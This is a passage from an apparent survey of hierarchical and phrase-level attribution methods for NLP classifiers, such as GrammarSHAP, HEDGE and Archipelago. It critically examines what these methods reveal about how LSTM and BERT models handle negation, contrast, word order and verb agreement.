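Grouping also changes the scores when two features can replace each other. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) gives an example with two such features and a third. The Shapley values are 1/6 for each of the two interchangeable features and 2/3 for the third. When those two are grouped, the Owen values are 1/4 for each and 1/2 for the third.

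The best-known use of this idea is the partition explainer in SHAP, the software library that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's method. It applies the same division at every level of a tree. The documentation calls its results Owen values, but Fulop points out that the Owen value has only one layer of groups and that the correct name for nested groups is the Winter value. According to Fulop, it is the library's default method for text. If users supply no tree, it uses a clustering that comes with the library, not a parser.

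Grouping saves a lot of computation if the tree is balanced. Each word needs one comparison for every combination of present and absent neighbouring groups, with one such group at each level of the tree. In a balanced tree over 16 words, each word is 4 levels down and needs 16 comparisons. In a tree that splits off one word at a time, the deepest words are 15 levels down and would need 32,768, unless the user caps the number of runs. Parse trees of English sentences are often closer to this second shape. A grammatical node can also have three or more branches, which a binary tree can't represent directly. SHAP's newer coalition explainer accepts any nested grouping, but the library's *Simple California Demo 2.0* warns that the computation at each level grows exponentially with the number of branches.

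With Owen and Winter values, as with REAT, a group's value always equals the sum of its members' values, so the tree shows how credit is divided but not where combining two phrases changes the output.

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by computing new Shapley values at each level of a parse tree, with each constituent as one player. In the example, "not bad" gets 0.70 as a unit, while its words get 0.83 and 0.08 at the level below, for a total of 0.91. The two levels can therefore disagree, and a reader can see it. The interaction between "not" and "bad" is +3.2 without "fun", but the gap of about −0.2 between the levels doesn't measure it because, as with "not bad" alone, Shapley values have already spread most of the interaction over the words.

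GrammarSHAP originally replaced absent words with words from other texts. Mosca and colleagues switched to a mask token, which made it about 60 times faster. The switch also stopped the token that separates sentences from getting a misleadingly high score, which had happened because inserting it changed the sentence's length. Across 20 texts, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds per explanation on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for the partition explainer and nearly an hour for ordinary Kernel SHAP with summed word scores. But in the examples Mosca and colleagues show, GrammarSHAP picked out favourable and unfavourable parts within a sentence, which the partition explainer did not. They report no numerical test of the explanations' quality.

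Training can also use grammatical groups. A reward model gives a whole generated text a single score, and *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Owen values to divide that score among the text's parts. On a summarisation task, dividing it among constituents gave a higher reward for the same computing time than dividing it among single tokens, because there were fewer parts to evaluate.

### Does the model use the grammar?

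The reasons to use a parser's tree are mostly practical. Its groups are phrases that people recognise, and finding them doesn't require running the model on many candidates. In "not funny, superb", HEDGE's formula as printed separates "not" from "funny", but a parser would probably keep the two together.

The shape of the tree, however, contains no information about the model. A network that ignores word order would get the same tree as BERT, and only the numbers at the nodes could differ. This matters most for the errors that an explanation ought to expose. Suppose that in "the plot is not bad but the acting is awful", a model wrongly lets "not" weaken "awful". A parse tree joins these words only at the top, where their interaction is mixed with the effect of "but" and every other link between the clauses.

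Long texts make this worse. Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and join the parse trees under one extra node. They do not consider interactions between sentences, although the IMDB reviews in their experiments average 326 words. Parsers also make mistakes, presumably more often on hastily written reviews than on edited prose.

The parser's groups could still be right. BERT may well combine words roughly along grammatical lines, and the scores for "while" are slight evidence that it sometimes does. A direct test would compare a parser's tree with one built from the model, using the same scoring method for both. The papers on REAT, LS-Tree and GrammarSHAP do not report such a test.

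### Groups that skip words

In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that each group be an unbroken run of words, which they call the "connecting rule". They do so because BERT's attention compares all the words of a text at once, giving neighbouring words no special status, and because some tasks depend on relating distant parts of the input.

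The second reason seems stronger. A network that can combine distant words may still have learned to combine mostly neighbours, but in MNLI the model has to compare two separate sentences. In the paper's main example, BERT predicts that one sentence about a buffet implies another, and the important link is between "available" in the first and "has a" in the second. Under the connecting rule, a group can include both only if it also includes everything between them. Without the rule, the method first joins "buffet" in one sentence to "buffet" in the other, and later joins "has a" to "available". In another example, it finds "don't know" and "know exactly" and then combines them as evidence for a contradiction.

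The method, HE (for "hierarchical explanations"), starts from single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are. It measures the interaction through some existing attribution method A, such as leave-one-out or LIME:

φᵢⱼ = |A(gᵢ) − A₋ⱼ(gᵢ)| + |A(gⱼ) − A₋ᵢ(gⱼ)|,

where A₋ⱼ(gᵢ) is the score of group *i* when group *j* is absent. In "not bad fun", with leave-one-out and the probabilities from the previous section, the interaction is 2.00 for "not" and "bad", 0.30 for "bad" and "fun", and 0.10 for "not" and "fun". The last pair is now a candidate even though "bad" stands between its words, but "not" and "bad" still merge first.

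With leave-one-out, the two halves of the formula are equal, and each is the absolute value of the four-term difference. Ju and colleagues use this to argue that HEDGE's interaction score is a special case of theirs. They also criticise HEDGE for omitting the absolute value, because without it two groups that reduce each other's scores don't count as interacting.

Allowing gaps makes the search longer. A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words to compare at the first step, of which only 19 are neighbours. Building the whole hierarchy takes 361 interaction scores, each needing about three runs of the model, though storing earlier outputs saves about half of those runs. The LIME version reuses a single set of altered texts. It scores one group without another by refitting the linear model on only the texts that lack the other group.

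### Did the gain survive publication?

The 2022 preprint reported a clear lead for HE, and the published 2023 version changed some of the numbers. The table gives AOPC in percentage points, averaged over two datasets (SST-2 and MNLI), two ways of removing words (deletion and padding), and two removal rates (10% and 20% of the words). The preprint has a single row for HE, apparently for the variant built on leave-one-out.

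| Method | 2022 preprint | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| HE, built on LIME | – | 68.5 |
| HE, built on leave-one-out | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |

The leave-one-out version's lead over plain LIME shrank from 6.6 points to 1.1, almost entirely because plain LIME's result improved. The highest figure, 68.5, needs some caution because it is the best result from several levels of the LIME version. Ju and colleagues tested each level separately because scores from different levels come from separate fits and are not comparable. To make the comparison fairer, they also kept the best of ten runs for plain LIME, but ten runs of one method probably differ less than ten levels of a hierarchy do.

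The comparison between leave-one-out with and without groups is cleaner, and HE gains 11 points in it. Some of this gain may come from the measure, since Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods that score text by erasing it.

Their ablation experiments tested the connecting rule. Merging neighbours with strong interactions beat using no groups, while random merging helped little or not at all. Dropping the connecting rule improved the results further on both datasets. The preprint measured how far BERT's accuracy fell after padding the top-ranked words, and the version without the rule beat the adjacent-only version at every percentage tested.

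Ju and colleagues conclude that the connecting rule harms the explanations. The random version makes it unlikely that HE does better just because it has more groups to choose from. The result shows that the rule excludes some groups whose removal matters to the prediction. It does not show how common long-distance interactions are, because a search over all pairs should find stronger combinations than a search over neighbours even if most of the model's interactions are local.

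Allowing gaps makes an explanation harder to read, because a group with gaps can't be drawn as a branch over neighbouring words. Ju and colleagues instead print one row per merge, showing only the newly formed group. They published these displays for thousands of examples and consider them easy to read, but did not test this with people, explaining that a reliable study would have to be larger than they could afford.

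### A tree from hyperbolic distances

The Poincaré Explanation (PE) of Chen, Li and colleagues also allows gaps, but it brings grammar back in another form. It places BERT's word vectors in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially from level to level, so trees fit in this space with little distortion. The "Poincaré ball" represents the whole space inside an ordinary ball, with distances stretching towards the edge.

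PE trains two matrices, called probes, to map the vectors into the new space. The semantic probe learns to place a text near a point that stands for its label. The syntax probe learns from parsed sentences in the Penn Treebank to make distances in that space reflect the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Words near the top of the tree end up near the centre of the space.

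The algorithm then gives every pair of words a weight. The weight is low if removing the pair greatly lowers the predicted probability, if the words are close together in the semantic space, and if both are near the centre of the syntactic space. The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest weight first and continues as if building a minimum spanning tree, which connects a set of points with the lowest total weight.

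Chen, Li and colleagues describe the removal term as an estimate of the Shapley value, but their formula is leave-one-out, which is the output for the full text minus the output without the word. They argue that a word's effect in the full text already includes its effects in smaller subsets, so those need not be computed. This is not true in general, because in the two-word model leave-one-out gives "bad" +2.0, while its Shapley value is 0. The term does not measure interaction either, because removing "superb film" lowers the probability a lot if "superb" is a strong word, whether or not it interacts with "film".

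PE is certainly fast: it is the bottom-up algorithm from the previous section that needed about 2 seconds for a Yelp review, far less than HE or HEDGE. Training the probes comes on top of that. Its AOPC was also the highest on all three datasets. With 20% of the words deleted, the results were:

| Method | Rotten Tomatoes | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| PE | 0.352 | 0.220 |
| HE, built on LIME | 0.195 | 0.072 |
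| HEDGE | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| HE, built on leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.092 |

TREC is a set of questions that a model sorts into six types. On Yelp, PE reached 0.138 and the LIME version of HE reached 0.075.

These figures provide little evidence about PE's trees, because Chen, Li and colleagues test a ranking of single words that does not depend on which words PE has joined. They rank each word by its leave-one-out score minus two weighted distances. Plain leave-one-out is not among the baselines, so it is unclear how much the hyperbolic distances contribute. In the ablation, removing the leave-one-out term hurt performance the most. The baselines also look weak, since the leave-one-out version of HE scores 0.117 here but 0.563 on SST-2 in Ju and colleagues' own evaluation, although the two collections of film-review sentences are closely related.

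The probes change which words PE groups together. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", PE groups "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when the syntactic term is on, but a second "the" replaces "center" when it is off. The group with "center" is easier to understand. Still, a probe can recover grammar from BERT's vectors even if the classifier doesn't use it, so the objection to a parser's tree also applies to this part of PE.

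### Interactions without a tree

Archipelago does not build a hierarchy. To find interacting words, Tsang and colleagues compute the four-term difference for every pair, adjacent or not, once with all the other words present and once with neutral tokens in their place. They square both results so that the sign does not matter, then average the squares. They keep the strongest few pairs, merge any that share a word, and score each resulting group and each remaining word separately. In one SST sentence, this linked pieces of words that were far apart.

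In tests on artificial functions with known interactions, this detector ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while most other methods did little better than chance on three of the four functions. Tsang and colleagues designed these functions around the two settings that their detector examines, so the margin is weaker evidence of how it performs on ordinary text.

The groups depend on how many pairs one keeps. In "not bad fun", the average squared interaction in logits is about 15.2 for "not" and "bad", 1.3 for "not" and "fun", and 0.4 for "bad" and "fun". Keeping only the strongest pair gives the groups "not bad" and "fun". Keeping the two strongest merges all three words into one group, because both pairs contain "not", and the negation no longer appears as a separate unit. A tree would show "not bad" at one level and the whole text at the next.

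## Where do LSTM and BERT classifiers succeed, and what misleads them?

Most published trees explain sentiment predictions on film reviews, and they usually illustrate a negation or a contrast that a model handled well or badly. A model can get some negations right without any interactions between words. Suppose it only adds up word scores, with −2.5 for "not", +2 for "good" and −2 for "bad". It gives "not good" a score of −0.5, which is rightly unfavourable, so it seems to have learned negation. But it gives "not bad" −4.5, because two unfavourable words can only make a favourable phrase through an interaction.

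Some small networks behave much like this. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a CNN and a one-layer Transformer (BERT is a much larger Transformer) captured the negation of positive adjectives but apparently not of negative ones. The CNN's score for a negated pair was a combination of the scores of its two words. Another test used 65 SST phrases starting with "not", "never" or "hardly". These words acted as additional unfavourable words, since removing them raised the score of every phrase, including the 17 favourable ones, whose scores should have fallen.

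### Does an LSTM learn negation?

Murdoch and colleagues used CD to look for a negation mechanism in their SST model. They searched the training set's parse trees for phrases of fewer than ten words that divide into two parts. The first part had to have one of eleven negation words, such as "not", "n't", "never", "lacks" or "nothing", among its first two words, and the second part had to be positive or negative. Because the human labels are noisy, they also accepted non-neutral phrases whose second part merely contained a non-neutral phrase.

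They then used the human label of each whole phrase to sort the phrases into positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", and negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". They computed each interaction by subtracting the CD scores of the negation word and the negated part from the CD score of the whole phrase.

The interactions of the two groups were clearly separate and lay towards the outer edges of the distribution for all phrases of fewer than five words, so the LSTM treated negations differently from ordinary word combinations. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, which Murdoch and colleagues interpret as a high rate of missed negations. Some of this overlap probably comes from subtracting the parts' scores, because leave-one-out scores for the parts already include the interaction between them.

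The result is good evidence that this LSTM did more than add up words. Mahé, which searches for interactions that hold across texts, provided similar evidence for another LSTM, in which "not" and "miss" interacted positively in nearly every sentence. But an interaction can have the right sign and still be too weak to reverse a phrase's sentiment. If "not" scores −0.5, "bad" −3 and "not bad" −1.5, the interaction is +2.0, but the phrase still counts as unfavourable. The published distributions show only the interactions, so we can't tell from them how often the LSTM reversed a phrase's sentiment.

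Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found that negative adjectives describing the same noun also interact positively, as "bad" and "awful" did in an earlier example. "Not" and "bad" are both unfavourable alone, so a little of their positive interaction may have the same cause. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since Murdoch and colleagues' negations stood out from the other phrases.

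### "Not a bad" and "never fails"

Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare their BERT and LSTM classifiers on the same SST reviews. BERT correctly labelled a positive review containing "not a bad", while the LSTM labelled it negative. The first cut in BERT's tree separates "not a bad" as a phrase that supports the positive label. In the LSTM's tree, "not" and "bad" do not combine, and "bad" pushes the prediction towards the negative label. BERT also correctly labelled a second positive review, containing "never fails", which the LSTM got wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT captured both interactions and the LSTM missed them.

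The conclusion about BERT is fairly secure. Adding up word scores doesn't work for either phrase, but HEDGE scores a phrase by running the model on it alone. The tree therefore shows directly that BERT treats "not a bad" as favourable, at least in isolation.

The conclusion about the LSTM is less secure, because HEDGE measures interactions relative to the predicted class, which in this case is "negative". Suppose the LSTM gives "negative" these probabilities:

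- for the empty text, 0.50
- for "not", 0.60
- for "bad", 0.90
- for "not bad", 0.65

This LSTM has learned something about negation, since "not" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.65, but that drop is too small to change the label. The interaction between the two words is 0.65 − 0.60 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.35. HEDGE's formula as printed would tend to separate them because they interact, as in the earlier example of "not funny, superb". A reader could easily mistake the resulting tree for one from a model on which "not" has no effect.

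Deleting "not" from the review and rerunning the LSTM would distinguish the two possibilities. The probability of "negative" would hardly change if the LSTM had ignored the word, but would rise a lot if it had used the negation and given it too little weight. Chen and colleagues don't report this test for either review.

Janizek and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method, Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice to measure how much one word changes another word's score. On "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, while a CNN trained from scratch predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. "Not" and "bad" interacted positively in DistilBERT. The CNN's interactions were mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The case suggests that extensive pretraining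 helps with double negatives, but it doesn't confirm Chen and colleagues' diagnosis, because the weaker model here is not an LSTM.

A model might also respond to "not" and "bad" appearing together, whatever their order. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) tested this on models trained on SST-2, using artificial sentences with a negation word, an ordinary adverb such as "very", or nothing before an adjective. In all the models tested, "not" had to come before "bad" to reverse the sentiment properly.

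### Praise and criticism in one review

When a review both praises and criticises a film, a change of sign in the tree is weaker evidence of an interaction, because the model may simply be adding the scores of a favourable and an unfavourable phrase. The sum takes the sign of the stronger phrase.

In the example from Jin and colleagues, SOC scored "a breath of fresh air" as favourable within a negative review, so BERT evidently did not treat every part of the review as negative. But the score is an average over contexts. Deleting the phrase from the actual review would show whether it counted in the film's favour there.

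In the example with "but", the contrast shown by the SOC and SCD trees reflects a real interaction. One heat map is weak evidence for this, but Chen and Jordan measured the interaction over whole datasets. They used LS-Tree to score it at the node directly above each "not" and "but", where the word joins its neighbours in the parse tree. The table gives the average score as a multiple of the same model's average over all nodes.

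| Word and model | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", LSTM | 1.75 | 0.96 | 2.17 |
| "not", BERT | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| "but", LSTM | 1.50 | 2.22 | 1.71 |
| "but", BERT | 2.15 | 3.39 | 2.45 |

BERT's figures for "but" are higher than the LSTM's on all three datasets. For "not", the two models are level on SST, and the LSTM is ahead on Yelp, which has by far the most training data. Chen and Jordan suggest that pretraining gives BERT an advantage on the smaller datasets and that the other models catch up with more examples. The multiples somewhat understate BERT's interactions, because its average node scores higher than the LSTM's on every dataset. They also don't show whether the interaction at "not" was large enough to reverse a phrase.

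Both models also gave the single word "not" a high score. On SST, its score was 2.58 times the average for the LSTM and 4.38 times the average for BERT. Chen and Jordan consider this inappropriate, because the word should matter only through what it negates. They suspect that the scores are high because "not" is more common in one class than in the other. BERT therefore seems to have a real negation mechanism but also to use the shortcut of treating "not" as a sign of a bad review.

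Singh and colleagues used ACD to diagnose why an LSTM with 86.2% accuracy on SST labelled another mixed review positive instead of negative. ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appears only where the two phrases join, so Singh and colleagues infer that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

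The tree doesn't establish that. If the first phrase scored +2.0 and the second −1.2, a model with no interaction would reach +0.8 and make the same mistake. "Great" may have outweighed the rest. To show an interaction, we would have to subtract both phrase scores from the score of the whole, but the figure shows the scores only as colours. Singh and colleagues present the example as anecdotal. Their more general point holds either way, because the tree shows that the model judged each phrase correctly and went wrong when combining them.

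The same doubt applies to an apparent success, in which an LSTM correctly labelled "a waste of good performance" negative and HEDGE picked out "waste of good" as the most important phrase. Chen and colleagues describe "waste" as flipping "of good" to negative, but a strongly negative score for "waste" and a mildly positive one for "of good" would also add up to a negative score.

### Two trees for one mistake

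Different methods can give very different explanations of the same error. Chen and colleagues' LSTM gave a positive label to a negative review that called a film a "bravura exercise in emptiness". HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive. ACD, applied to the same prediction, gave both words the opposite signs and showed no such reversal.

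According to HEDGE, then, the LSTM interpreted each word correctly but combined them badly, while according to ACD it misjudged the words themselves. These faults would need different remedies. More examples of the two words might help the model interpret them but would not necessarily help it combine them.

Chen and colleagues count ACD's scores as wrong because they contradict what the words mean. That test is unreliable here because the LSTM made a mistake and may well have learned an odd meaning for a rare word like "bravura". A better argument for HEDGE is that its score for a word is, by definition, correct about how the LSTM classifies that word alone, while CD's score can have the wrong sign, as it did in the subtraction task of Arras and colleagues.

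HEDGE's word scores are therefore more believable, but its account of the mistake claims more than they support. It scores "bravura exercise" as favourable, "in emptiness" as unfavourable and the whole as favourable, but adding the scores of the two parts could give the same result. Replacing "bravura" with a neutral word would show whether the positive label depended on it, and removing "emptiness" would show which way that word pushed the prediction in context. Because the comparison covers one sentence and tests no edits, the disagreement mainly shows that a tree can look like a clear diagnosis and still be wrong.

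### Phrases that act as rules

A phrase can also settle a prediction in relation extraction. Jin and colleagues combined SCD scores with ACD's clustering to explain an LSTM that had correctly predicted the relation "siblings" for a TACRED sentence. They kept the groups whose scores passed a threshold and obtained the phrase "a sister, O-Person", where "O-Person" stands for the second person's name. CD did not find this phrase in the same sentence. They also extracted patterns for a person's origin, such as "[nationality] citizen" and "tribal member from [country]".

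These patterns are sensible, and a person would also look for "a sister". But Jin and colleagues explained only TACRED examples that contained a relation and that the model had labelled correctly, so the extraction could not show where a rule fails. "A sister" followed by a name doesn't establish whose sister she is. In the invented sentence "Anna's lawyer spoke to a sister, Maria, of the victim", Anna and Maria are not siblings, but a model that relied on the phrase would probably label them as siblings. The LSTM's F1 score, which reflects both missed relations and false alarms, was 0.64 out of 1, so the model made many errors of one or both kinds. Testing the phrase in new sentences would show how many of them come from this rule.

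Singh and colleagues made a similar list for sentiment by averaging each phrase's score over the ACD trees for the SST validation set. Their LSTM's strongest positive words included "glorious" and "pleasurable", and its strongest negative words included "grotesque", "nowhere" and "sleep". The five-word phrases, which count punctuation as a word, included "a delightful coming-of-age story" and "ultimately a pointless endeavor". All the phrases they list have the expected sentiment.

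Most of these phrases contain words that pull in the same direction, so they show what convinces the LSTM but little about how it handles reversals. They also suggest what could mislead it. "Sleep" is a fair clue that a reviewer was bored, but it would count against a documentary about insomnia. (Hate-speech classifiers can rely on the names of social groups in the same way, and researchers have used phrase scores to correct them.)

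The patterns that Jin and colleagues extracted for SST include some less obvious combinations, such as "frighteningly evocative" as a rule for the positive class and "neither funny nor provocative" as a rule for the negative one. DistilBERT treated "painfully funny" much like "frighteningly evocative". Janizek and colleagues found that "painfully" had a negative score alone but a large positive interaction with "funny".

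### How much does word order matter?

The cases so far are hand-picked sentences. Chen and colleagues try to compare the models over many texts with a cohesion score. For each text, they take the phrase with the highest HEDGE score, remove its words and put them back one at a time in random places. They repeat this 100 times and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls on average. A large fall should mean that the prediction depended on those words being together.

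| Model and method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, HEDGE | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| LSTM, HEDGE | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| LSTM, ACD | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| CNN, HEDGE | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Scattering the phrase lowers BERT's probability by about 12 percentage points on SST and the LSTM's by only 2. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT is more sensitive than the LSTM to changes in important phrases and tends to use context. The difference fits the "not a bad" example.

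The result has other possible explanations, though. HEDGE chooses a different phrase for each model, and the phrases may differ in length. The scattered words also break up other phrases. BERT learned from ordinary prose and may become less certain about any jumbled text, whether or not the scattered phrase was important. Chen and colleagues do not report a control that scatters an unimportant phrase of the same length and compares how far the model's certainty falls in each case.

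The average loss of 0.124 also doesn't show how the loss is spread across reviews. Every review might lose a little, or about one in eight might lose almost everything because it depends on a negation, while the others lose nothing.

Other experiments make the second pattern more likely. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled all the input words instead of one phrase. They fine-tuned BERT-based classifiers on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes SST-2. On many of the tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same after shuffling. Each word's contribution also barely changed. Pham and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues, which in sentiment analysis are words with a strong sentiment.

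In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), a search program received the words of each text without their order and arranged them into a plausible one. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT then classified the result. On SST-2, BERT kept at least 94% of its accuracy on the original texts. The paper concludes that the trained models need some word order, but that the order carries little information because a program can mostly guess it from the words.

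BERT may well use word order more than the LSTM does, as the cohesion scores suggest, but either model can classify most film reviews without using it much. This explains how an LSTM can label about 85% of reviews correctly and still get "never fails" wrong.

### Tests with written sentences

The direct way to test how a model handles negation is to write many sentences with negations and count its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did this with CheckList, a tool that fills templates with words from lists. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design but more thorough pretraining, after fine-tuning both on SST-2. It also tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The figures are the percentages of test sentences that each system got wrong.

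| Example | BERT | RoBERTa | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 13.2 | 2.6 | 18.8 to 54.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 | 90.4 to 100 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0 | 30.2 | 98.4 to 100 |
| "Do I think this company is bad? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 | 81.6 to 96.8 |

In the first row, BERT is correct about 87% of the time. This supports Chen and colleagues' examples, since "not a bad" and "never fails" also place the negation close to the word it affects. But those examples show BERT under the easiest conditions. When the negation comes at the end, BERT is nearly always wrong, presumably because "awful" decides the label. HEDGE revealed the same kind of mistake in the LSTM.

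RoBERTa's much lower error rate in the second row suggests that BERT's problem comes from its training, not its network design. Both models learned from film reviews, but the test sentences are mostly about airlines, so their error rates on film reviews could be lower. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test an LSTM, so there is no equally direct comparison between BERT and LSTMs.

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected errors from four models trained on six sentiment datasets. The models were BERT, a bidirectional LSTM, the pretrained model ELMo and a classifier that ignores word order. After removing wrongly labelled sentences, they had 836 that all four models got wrong, or 11.7% of the test data. They marked 97 of these errors as involving negation and 185 as mixing praise and criticism. Nearly a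 third of the mixed sentences contained a "but" clause. BERT and the LSTM therefore share many errors, which cannot be found by comparing their explanation trees for a review that only one of them gets wrong.

They also compared 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly classified sentences that contained a negation. The negation didn't affect the words that carried the sentiment in 80% of the correct sentences, compared with 25% of the incorrect ones. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learn to ignore most negations. A model that ignored them would still get most of the correct group right, so accuracy on ordinary sentences with "not" overstates how well a model handles the word.

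The average distance between the negation and the word it affected was similar in both groups, at 2.5 words in sentences classified correctly and 2.7 in those classified incorrectly. This seems to contradict the CheckList results, where greater distance was associated with far more errors. The difference probably arises because writers seldom put the two far apart, so ordinary sentences rarely test a model on long distances.

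Pretraining alone teaches BERT little about negation. *What BERT is not* (2019) had the model complete simple statements before any fine-tuning. For statements like "A robin is a ___", BERT always ranked the true completion above a false one, but after "A robin is not a ___" it ranked the false one higher every time. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) measured how much less often models repeat a word when a negation in the previous sentence means it no longer makes sense. The negation had almost no effect on the smaller version of BERT, while the large version of RoBERTa did best, with such repetitions dropping by over 50%. Filling in a word is a different task from classifying a review, but these results suggest that BERT learned much of how to handle "not a bad" from the labelled reviews used in fine-tuning.

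Newer language models still make errors with negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open-weight models often answer negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

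## What do phrase scores show about grammar in LSTM language models?

A sentiment classifier can label most film reviews correctly without relying much on word order, so its explanations reveal little about grammar. Predicting the next word depends on grammar more often. After "The boys near the car", a language model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. An LSTM language model uses the same equations as the classifiers but has a logit for every word in its vocabulary. CD can therefore split the logits for "greet" and "greets" just as it splits those for "positive" and "negative".

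*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) used this method to find out what determines the verb number and pronoun gender a model predicts. The main model, trained on Wikipedia text, had two LSTM layers of 650 units each. A second language model gave similar results.

### Changing which part gets an interaction

CD assigns every product involving other words to γ, the part for the rest of the text. This rule is poorly suited to analyzing verb agreement. The subject determines the form of the verb, but the words between them determine when a verb is due, and those words act on the stored subject through the gates. Each time they do, the original rule moves some of the subject's information to γ.

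Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD) lets the researcher choose which products count towards the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues made three main changes to the standard assignment:

- If the phrase supplies the content and the rest of the text supplies the gate, the product goes to β, the phrase's part. If the roles are reversed, it stays in γ.
- The product of two biases goes to β while the LSTM is reading the phrase, a rule they took from Singh and colleagues.
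- The shares within a gate are averages over all orders, not only those in which the bias comes first. Putting the bias first gives it a larger share.

In the earlier table of sixteen products, the first two changes would add −0.04, −0.02 and 0.05 to β, lowering the phrase's part from 0.51 to 0.50.

They measured a word's contribution to a prediction by dividing its part of the predicted word's logit by the whole logit. They did this for every earlier word, including the noun between subject and verb. They also repeated the choice between two verb forms with only some of the information. One version kept only the subject's part. Another put all the words in γ and kept only what came from the gate biases and the LSTM's starting state. A third kept the subject's part but left out every product with a gate bias.

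### Singular as the default

The test sentences came from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), who had studied the same LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct verb form got the higher score.

| Example | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
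|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| "The boys greet" | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| "The boy near the car greets" | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| "The boys near Pat greet" | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

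The biases alone nearly always favour a singular verb, while a plural subject alone is almost always enough for a plural one. In sentences like "The boys near Pat greet", the full model is right only 68.9% of the time, but the subject's contribution alone gives the right answer in 98.3% of cases. In most of its errors, the LSTM had evidently kept the subject's number, but other contributions outweighed it.

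The average contributions show the same asymmetry. Plural verbs got their largest contribution from the subject, whereas singular verbs also got a large contribution from words without grammatical number. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the LSTM predicts a singular verb by default and a plural one only when the subject provides enough evidence.

The biases in the LSTM's gates make the singular its default, even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text. The plural forms were probably more common because a form like "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". The biases in the output layer reflect this frequency and are higher on average for plural verbs.

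The second leaning affects how to read the table because the "subject only" scores include the output bias. Without that bias, accuracy rises from 73.3% to 91.3% for "The boy greets" and from 93.0% to 99.7% for "The boy near the car greets". The output bias can therefore explain the drop from 99.2% to 93.0% in the latter case, which Jumelet and colleagues treat as confirmation that the LSTM relies on information outside a singular subject. A singular subject usually does favour a singular verb, though sometimes too weakly to overcome the output layer's leaning.

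The last column also gives weaker support than the paper suggests. Jumelet and colleagues write that the model strongly prefers plural verbs without the gate biases. But it still chooses the singular correctly in 60.5% to 76.2% of cases. Their description fits an earlier calculation, which put the bias first in every order and gave only 7.7% to 14.8%. Both calculations show that singular verbs depend more on the biases than plural verbs do, but the size of the difference varies widely between them.

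Lakretz and colleagues had tested the LSTM more directly by switching off one unit at a time. Without one unit, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to chance, while accuracy with plural subjects hardly changed. Without another, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. So the LSTM also stores that a subject is singular, at least when a second noun could interfere, instead of relying on the default alone.

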